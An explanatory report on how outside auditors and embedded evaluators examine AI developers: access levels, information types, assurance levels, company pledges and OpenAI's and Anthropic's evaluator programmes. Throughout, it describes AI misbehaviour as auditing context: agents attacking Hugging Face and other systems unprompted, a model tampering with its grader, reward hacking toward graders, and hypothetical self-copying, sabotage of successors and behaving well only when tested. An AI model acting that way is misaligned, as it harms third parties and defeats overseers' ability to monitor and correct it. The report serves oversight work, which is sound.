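# What safety audits of AI developers may require from staff and internal systems

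## Who audits AI developers and what information they can ask for

A safety audit of an AI developer is an outside examination, using information that is not public, of whether the company's models and practices are as safe as it claims. The auditor may be a regulator, an expert appointed by a regulator, or an evaluator working by agreement with the developer. Such audits are new. Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, began hosting outside evaluators for long stays only in the autumn of 2026. No standards yet govern how evaluators and companies work together, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

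An auditor's dependence on the developer is easiest to see when nobody outside the company can use the model. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an unreleased model can break into a well-defended computer network. The developer runs the model on its own machines, keeps the test scores in its own files, and employs the people who watched the model improve. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that most research happens inside the leading labs, so outsiders and policymakers struggle to tell how fast it is moving. Auditors therefore have to ask developers for information, and the dispute is over what they may ask for and who may refuse.

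A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm to others, such as breaking into networks. Evaluators test for capabilities and tendencies separately, because a model may be able to attack a network but never do it unless someone tells it to. Some tests measure what a system can do, and others check whether it lies or exceeds its instructions.

A low score on a capability test may also understate what a model can do, because the result depends on how hard the tester tried. An auditor who sees only the score cannot know what sort of effort went into it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, examined that claim in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk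 Report* (2025). Its staff thought it plausible that the same model could reliably do hour-long software tasks inside a very expensive set-up, such as one that takes a vote over a thousand attempts, but they did not think this made the model dangerous.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use exclusively within the organisation that develops it. For example, a company deploys a model internally when its programmers use the unreleased model to write the company's code. The paper notes that Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI in 2024. An audit that begins when a product goes on sale will miss whatever the model did in the months before, and if a company never sells its best model, that model will not be audited at all.

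### Three kinds of auditor

Regulators have legal powers to question AI developers. The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's AI Act, can send a developer a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers, with penalties for false or misleading replies. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI labs, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A regulator's power to ask questions does not by itself require a developer to bring in an independent evaluator. NPR found no law that requires this, though the AI Act recommends it for large developers.

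Auditors admitted by agreement with the developer have done most of the testing so far. Some are government bodies with no power to compel the companies to cooperate. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. Under its agreement, CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. Its team found two previously unknown security flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. On further analysis, which a shorter engagement might not have allowed, the team combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

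Private evaluators often get short engagements. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to a model called Astra before its release and received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR's account of its dealings with them partly supports this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and they had no right to approve the industry-wide report. But each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, and METR wrote that it sometimes left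 out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

An embedded evaluator, which OpenAI calls an "embedded assessor", is an outside auditor who works inside the developer for weeks or months. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined piece of work.

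Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. Both involve a daily presence, but the examiners' authority differs. A resident bank examiner answers to a regulator that the bank cannot dismiss, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them.

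One organisation can fill several of these roles. METR works with developers by agreement, partners with the UK institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The same specialist might therefore see records that a company shares voluntarily and later advise the authority that can demand them. This overlap is hard to avoid because there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world.

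### What an auditor can ask for

The least intrusive request is for existing documents and test results. For its 2025 review, METR received the unredacted risk report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that the model fell below the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy. Auditors can learn from such records what the company concluded and why, but they can't use them to assess anything it never tested.

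Access to the model lets the auditor run new tests, and developers can grant different levels of it. With an interface, the auditor types requests and reads the answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can expose a plan that the answer conceals, though METR warned in the same review that a model might act on a bad motive without writing it down. Checkpoints are copies of the model saved during training, and they let an auditor see when a behaviour appeared. OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints since GPT-4, and outside tests of GPT-5 covered areas including deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so developers have the most reason to guard them.

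Auditors need logs of what a model did and what the company's monitoring systems flagged to assess any claim about the model's conduct in ordinary use. For example, Apollo is to assess, among other claims, whether OpenAI's models have ever tried to subvert their developers during internal use. New tests can't show what the models did in the past, so OpenAI is providing records of flagged behaviour. Internal messages would show what employees told one another about a model before anybody wrote a report, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's assessors has access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

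Employees can also give their own account in an interview, in writing or through a survey. In 2025, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which the safety argument depended, then followed up on particular answers. It asked how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what it had done about a "deceptive AI persona" seen in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. Anthropic answered some questions in writing, and its staff answered others on calls.

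Surveys can reach more people than interviews but yield weaker evidence. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied in part on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) judged that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. METR's earlier research had also found that people answering such surveys are poorly calibrated. Asking employees therefore doesn't guarantee that auditors will learn what a model can do, though an interviewer can at least ask for the example behind an opinion.

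Auditors may also find it hard to use what employees tell them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which let it publish information from staff discussions only if it can establish that information independently or if OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation.

### Four types of information

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) offers a tidier way to sort these requests, using four categories from earlier work by Aidan Homewood and others on outside compliance reviews. Internal auditors work for the company and report to its board, so they are not auditors in the sense used here, but they too must work out what they need to see.

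| Type | Examples | What it lets an auditor judge | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, safety policies | Who is responsible and what the company intends | Low |
| Procedural | Internal procedures, system documentation, evaluation methods | Whether the controls are well designed | Moderate |
| Operational | Staff interviews, walkthroughs, incident records, internal communications | Whether people follow the controls in practice | Medium to high |
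| Technical | Model weights, system logs, test results, infrastructure details | How the model and its safeguards behave | Highest |

The list is useful because it ties each type of information to a type of conclusion. METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain its model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous uses, relying only on procedural information, without using the model's weights. This allowed METR to judge whether the method was sound, but not to determine what the model would do. Gomez and colleagues illustrate the gap between procedure and practice with Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits of actual operations found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures. They take from the auditing profession the general rule that an auditor with less than some minimum of access can offer only "limited assurance" and should say so.

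The categories in the table overlap. The paper lists logs as both procedural and technical information, and an engineer's remark in an interview may disclose a technical secret. The ranking by security risk also doesn't measure how much a request intrudes on a person. Model weights are the most dangerous item on the list to lose, but they contain no one's private conversations, except perhaps by accident. Staff messages could pose no security risk and still deeply embarrass the people who wrote them.

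### Company secrets and personal data

A refusal to give an auditor information can protect confidential business information or personal data. Confidential business information is information that a company may lawfully keep from competitors and the public, such as its training methods. Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable person, including an employee at work. The company can choose to share its own secrets with an auditor under a promise of confidentiality, but it cannot simply waive its employees' rights over data about them. A single message can contain both kinds of information, for example if an engineer describes a training method and then complains about a manager.

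Developers' published reasons for withholding information have mostly concerned protecting company secrets. Anthropic redacted details in its 2025 report about how it filters training data, how it trains models and how its models differ across generations, citing the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. METR, which had read the full text, agreed with both reasons. Evaluators have also developed ways to keep such secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename. This protects a company's secrets quite well but does less for an employee who worries that the auditor or the employer will read their messages at all.

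Lawyers assess such demands with two tests, necessity and proportionality. A demand is necessary only if its stated purpose requires it and no less intrusive means would achieve that purpose. It is proportionate only if the intrusion does not outweigh what the demand achieves.

There are four views on what an auditor may demand. The broadest is that auditors should see what employees see, because an outsider cannot know in advance which documents or conversations will matter. The second is that the developer and the auditor should agree on the scope beforehand, so that the auditor gets only the access needed to check a given claim and the company's other secrets stay confidential. Under European Union law, access rests on the state's authority, and a regulator can compel a company to provide whatever is necessary for the regulator's task. The fourth view is that employees' privacy limits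 what auditors can demand, even when the company is willing to cooperate.

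## The view that auditors should see what employees see

Supporters of broad access want an auditor to work inside the developer much as an employee does, reading documents, talking to the people who train the models, and following up anything odd without first having to specify it in a request. Their favourite example is from July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests on a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo concludes that outside testing needs evaluators with access equivalent to an employee's.

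The attack is good evidence that testing only the finished model happens too late. It is weaker evidence that employee-level access would have let auditors prevent the attack, since OpenAI's own employees had that access and didn't prevent it. But an embedded evaluator would have had less stake in the model's success than employees did, and perhaps more freedom to report what went wrong.

"Employee-level" access has to refer to a particular kind of employee, because no employee sees everything. In October 2026, METR wrote that evaluators should ideally be able to use the same code and computing systems as a staff researcher who works on similar problems, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). These would include the simulation tools and the code that trains the models. This is much more access than outside testers normally get,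 but it excludes unrelated material such as payroll records and the chief executive's email.

### Records that an outsider cannot name

An outside auditor usually starts with a list of requests, which can only cover things the auditor already knows about or suspects. Suppose an engineer notices during training that a model has been tampering with the program that grades its work. She writes a memo and fixes the grader. If the published safety report doesn't mention the memo, an auditor who has read the report has no reason to ask for it, and the company can answer every request truthfully without producing it. An auditor who worked alongside the staff might hear about it in conversation.

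Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, apply similar reasoning to whole models. Unless the company tells them, auditors may not know about a large training run or an internal deployment, and either could account for a disproportionate share of the company's risk. Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power. If the projects an auditor knows about used only four-fifths of the company's computing last year, the rest needs an explanation, which may be bad bookkeeping or a hidden model. They concede that this is technically hard, and that in less thorough audits the auditor will probably have to take the company's word.

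Instead of naming each record, auditors could ask for a category, such as every memo about a model interfering with its own tests. This helps, but they must then rely on someone at the company to judge which memos fit the description.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged this problem at his own company. Its risk reports and model cards (the documents it publishes alongside new models) run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him as saying "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The choice can shape a finding without anyone lying. For example, a company could test its model under ten sets of conditions, report accurately on the three it documented best, and leave out the other seven.

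Brundage and colleagues propose several checks on how a company selects evidence. Auditors could repeat a sample of the company's own tests, pick logs at random, and compare what the company publishes with what it keeps private. If the company refuses access without adequate justification, they should draw an adverse inference, treating the refusal as a reason to doubt the company's claim. Most of these checks require the auditor, rather than the company, to choose the evidence, but they don't require the auditor to work in the company's offices. The worry about selection therefore supports slightly narrower access than employees have.

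### Risk outside the released model

A complete file on one model would still leave out much of the risk. A developer has many versions of its models at once, including research models, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company. The product also changes after the audit. If the company gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter, last month's test results may no longer apply.

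Auditors can also go wrong by examining one part of a system and drawing a conclusion about the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still help to carry it out when other software links many of its actions together. Or a company may protect its public service well but its training computers badly, which leaves the model's weights open to theft. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the company's models, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes decisions and under what incentives.

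Apollo Research adds that some dangers can arise long before a release. A model with goals its developers did not intend might set up unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, or try to corrupt the training of its successor. The company might not notice if its monitors don't cover every internal use, and testing the model alone cannot show whether they do. Apollo also lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the limits of late testing. A model with this ability could pass by behaving well only during tests.

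This is a convincing case for auditing the whole company, but an auditor could in principle do that through negotiated requests for monitoring records, incident logs and decision papers. The case for placing auditors inside the company depends more on the records that nobody outside knows to ask for.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much access an auditor needs depends on how sure the public wants to be. Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each adding to the access auditors get at the previous level.

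| Level | Time | Information | Access to staff | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; an organisation chart; written statements from the company | Interviews with key staff about governance and reporting lines | No glaring problems in one system, taking the company's statements largely at face value |
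| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Partial access to the models' inner workings; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; safety cases, decision records and past incidents | Interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams | Direct evidence that practice matches policy in the areas examined; hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud may escape |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models and to training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Interviews with all relevant staff; continuous access to relevant internal communications about safety and security | Conclusions highly likely to be true; only very sophisticated deception should escape |
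| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; inspection of weights, training data and hardware | Full organisational access for several independently selected teams; interviews at short notice | Conclusions hold even if the company is actively trying to cheat |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could also report that they had repeated the company's own capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. AAL-2 is the first level to include a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The paper compares AAL-4 to the verification of arms control treaties, and suggests that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI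 safety.

The authors estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The latter might include, for example, any company that had, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the best then available. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but guessed that these might become possible in early and late 2027, respectively, if heavy investment began soon.

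The near-term recommendation only partly solves the problem of unknown records. According to the paper, an AAL-2 auditor can miss an undisclosed training run, and only an AAL-3 auditor has the authority to examine any system. METR's access at Anthropic falls between the two levels because the company keeps some things off limits, including its model architecture.

The confidence column contains predictions. Evaluators had piloted only AAL-1 audits when the paper appeared, so no record existed of how often an AAL-2 audit catches the negligence it targets. Some of the co-authors also work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get more work and influence if developers adopted the scheme. That is a reason to want evidence from people who don't conduct audits, though it doesn't make the scheme wrong.

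### The September 2026 pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on each leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not its competitors followed. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei wanted them to check the company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

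Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X the same day that giving independent evaluators employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", but that they and the company should agree on scope and access before testing, and that the company could protect sensitive information. This qualified the pledge, because an assessor who must settle the scope in advance can't browse the records the way an employee might. thezvi argues that the programme OpenAI announced in November does not meet the pledge.

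On 18 September, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access "comparable to an employee's", so that evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. The deal isn't exclusive on either side, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

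Despite the promise of free publication, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks said in the report carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking approval over the full text.

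Reuters reported that by 15 October Anthropic was developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publishing terms. METR was in the third tier and SecureBio in the first. Anthropic described all its partnerships other than METR's as at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so METR was the only evaluator that had what Amodei had promised a month earlier.

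A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A legal duty to admit evaluators would matter most at a company that doesn't want them, where the problem of hidden records is also likely to be worst.

### The evaluators' letter

An auditor who can see everything is of limited use if the company controls what they publish or how they earn a living. On the day Anthropic named Faculty, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on this problem. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on all frontier AI companies to let embedded evaluators examine their models, any significant incident of real-world harm, and their training, deployment and oversight practices.

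The letter's minimum conditions include independence. An AI company should not own or govern its evaluator, the two should have no other significant business with each other, and no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds. The evaluator should keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce any conflicts of interest. Companies should also admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and encourage them to report where they disagree with one another or with the company's employees. The conditions also include openness about methods, findings, the terms of the evaluation and the evaluator's access. Readers who know what an auditor could not see are less likely to take the absence of a reported problem as evidence that there was none.

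These conditions are hard to apply. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The letter permits payment that doesn't depend on the findings. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so whether it meets the condition on other commercial business depends on how much of that work involves Anthropic. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, yet critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

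### Private messages and irrelevant secrets

Admitting several evaluators makes it harder for a company to rely on one friendly auditor, but it also gives more outsiders access to the company's internal information. The main objection to employee-level access is that most of what an employee can see has nothing to do with safety. Searching the company's messages for a model's name might turn up evidence that the model deceived its testers, along with an employee's account of a medical appointment and the launch date of an unrelated product. An auditor checking whether the model can break into networks needs only the evidence of deception.

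The companies have mostly worried that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and the measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express. But employees may say less to an auditor when a colleague is watching.

Supporters of broad access reply that auditors can see secrets without being allowed to remove or publish them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on devices the company monitors, under confidentiality agreements, with liability for breaches. They also borrow the idea of a "clean team" from mergers, where a small group may study the other firm's confidential information before the deal but stays out of any decision in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An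 auditing firm could likewise restrict the most sensitive material to a few people, publish a redacted report, and give the full version to the AI company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

They also argue that broad access can have limits. The paper ties access to the risk a company's systems pose and to the level of assurance the audit is meant to provide. Even at AAL-3, the auditor's continuous access to communications covers only relevant ones about safety and security.

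This reply works fairly well for trade secrets, which a company mainly wants to keep from competitors. But it doesn't account for the fact that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk. If Anthropic keeps its model architecture off limits and something about the architecture makes a model harder to monitor, METR may be unable to find out, and may not know what it has missed.

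The reply is weaker for private messages, because an auditor who never repeats them has still read them. Limiting the auditor to messages about safety would require someone to sort the messages first. If the company sorts them, it is again choosing the evidence, which employee-level access was supposed to prevent. An auditor doing the sorting would have to look at the private messages to exclude them.

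Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. Investigators have already used AI for analysis, though to save time rather than to protect sensitive material. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site at OpenAI and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote in August 2026 that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. An AI filter with those faults could pass private messages to the auditor and leave out important evidence.

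## The view that developers and auditors should agree the scope

AI developers generally want to agree beforehand on what an auditor will see, starting from the question the audit should answer. For example, to find out whether a company's monitoring software would catch a model that tried to sabotage its successor, an auditor needs the monitoring records, access to the model, and a conversation with the engineers who built the monitors. She doesn't need the company's pricing plans for next year or the messages of unrelated teams.

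OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a policy along these lines. By default, OpenAI gives outside testers only models and information that it intends to make public, but it gives them more when an evaluation requires it. For example, it let biology experts try their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests. They could have learned little about the danger from a model that refuses to discuss viruses.

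The same example shows why developers treat each additional user as a security risk. Anyone who stole a tester's login to a helpful-only model would get its dangerous capabilities without the safeguards. The risk an auditor adds depends on how many people already have the same access. Six auditors on company laptops add little risk if hundreds of employees can already use the model, but much more if only ten can.

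Developers also point out that nobody has settled what an embedded evaluator should see, so each contract is partly an experiment. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI wants evaluators to disclose which system they tested and which tools it could use. This is sensible, since two teams can get different results from the same model if only one of them gives it a web browser. But evaluators have already proposed standards, including AEF-1 and the conditions in their open letter, so a company that rejects those can't blame the problem entirely on a lack of standards.

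The developers' best argument may be that a willing company can offer help that is hard to compel. When OpenAI tested how dangerous its model gpt-oss could become through retraining, few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment. The company therefore spent several weeks sharing its results with outside assessors and asking how to improve the method. It recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A regulator could have demanded the same files, but would probably have found it harder to get engineers to discuss unfinished work. Still, a company can cooperate while being subject to legal powers, and it may be more forthcoming with an auditor if it knows that a regulator could question it later.

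### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

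- It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team will check that the monitoring works.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will check the same thing from outside.
- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

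Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The clause on auditors doesn't mention whether what was intended is enough. For example, a company might design a monitor to read one in every hundred of a model's actions. If the monitor did so without fault, it would be operating as intended, even though it would leave 99% of the actions unread.

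The accord also leaves open how auditors should conduct their reviews, as Reuters noted. The companies have no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and will meet regularly to work out standards themselves. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports that the accord contains no means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The signatories said it might later make sense to turn the four steps into law. Until then, each company can negotiate with its own auditor over access, payment and publication.

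### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Seven weeks later, OpenAI announced its first agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026. The pilot assessors are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each engagement begins with an agreed scope. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules that also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

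| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing monitors missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
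| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety case documents | A report under its own editorial control, with redactions and nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Access to internal models and systems | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

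Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that someone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the agreement also specifies which models and periods Apollo may examine. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unflattering.

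Auditing definite claims has an advantage over open-ended browsing because readers can see what would count against the claims. One logged attempt at subversion would refute the claim about internal use. Finding no logged attempts would be weaker evidence, and its strength would depend on how much internal use the monitors cover. Apollo can also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". This matters because outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's reason for withholding a document, and OpenAI can truthfully cite commercial sensitivity even when the document is also embarrassing.

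METR's review is limited to one reinforcement learning run, OpenAI's largest. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards it for the results. The choice of run is easy to defend, since earlier joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research had found that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions as this training continues. METR sets its own priorities within the run. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, quoted by thezvi, that METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. METR and OpenAI have yet to agree the scope of a second project, on OpenAI's monitoring.

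Transluce's terms are the most fully documented. Its staff will have six weeks from early December, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and both sides intend a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve each embedded staff member. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected the conclusions. A reader could therefore learn that OpenAI had refused to show a particular test, even without learning its results.

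Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's. It specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and its researchers will help OpenAI debug training runs. According to thezvi, the arrangement resembles contract work, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire turned down. The work may well make the models safer, but it does little to help the public judge whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

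### Less than an employee sees

Critics compared these terms unfavorably with Altman's September pledge of employee-like access. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. Von Arx asked people to imagine an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved coworkers. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening, given what Altman had promised, and nobody had a good answer, according to thezvi.

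Tomek Korbak, another dismissed researcher, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. The published terms support the dismissed employees' account on this point, though people who have been dismissed may hold a grudge.

OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees beyond those it has already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing "key, relevant and timely safety claims". This is a fair defence of limiting an audit's scope, but it doesn't justify calling a scoped audit employee-like.

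How much the auditors' lack of access to Slack matters depends on the claim they are checking. Transluce is judging whether OpenAI's tests cover the right behaviours, so it mostly needs the tests and their results. Apollo wants to know whether models have attempted subversion during internal use. An engineer may have seen a model do something odd that no monitor flagged, and mentioned it only in a Slack message to a colleague. OpenAI could have agreed to a search of the relevant channels without giving the auditors access to every conversation in the company.

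The choice of questions leaves the more serious gap. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor can assess every agreed claim thoroughly without learning whether a manager ignored the company's release rules.

The investigation after the Hugging Face attack shows how an agreed scope can shape what the public learns. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking into systems for two months, but OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the single week in which the agents attacked Hugging Face. The investigators published a 91-page report on that week. OpenAI's own 38-page account covered the whole two months in less depth, so readers had to rely mostly on the company for what happened in the other weeks.

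Agreement also allowed the investigation to grow. OpenAI first planned for two days of work at its offices but ended up allowing six, over three visits. The investigators noticed gaps in their data and received a more complete set of transcripts on the last visit, according to Reuters. They praised the access that OpenAI eventually provided, but they could only ask it to fill gaps they had noticed.

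### The right to publish

The terms on which evaluators can publish have improved considerably in a year. In November 2025, OpenAI released excerpts from contracts that required testers to get its written approval before publishing any research. The contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models, and anything a tester discovered by using one, as OpenAI's confidential information. A tester who found that an unreleased model could break into networks would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish the finding.

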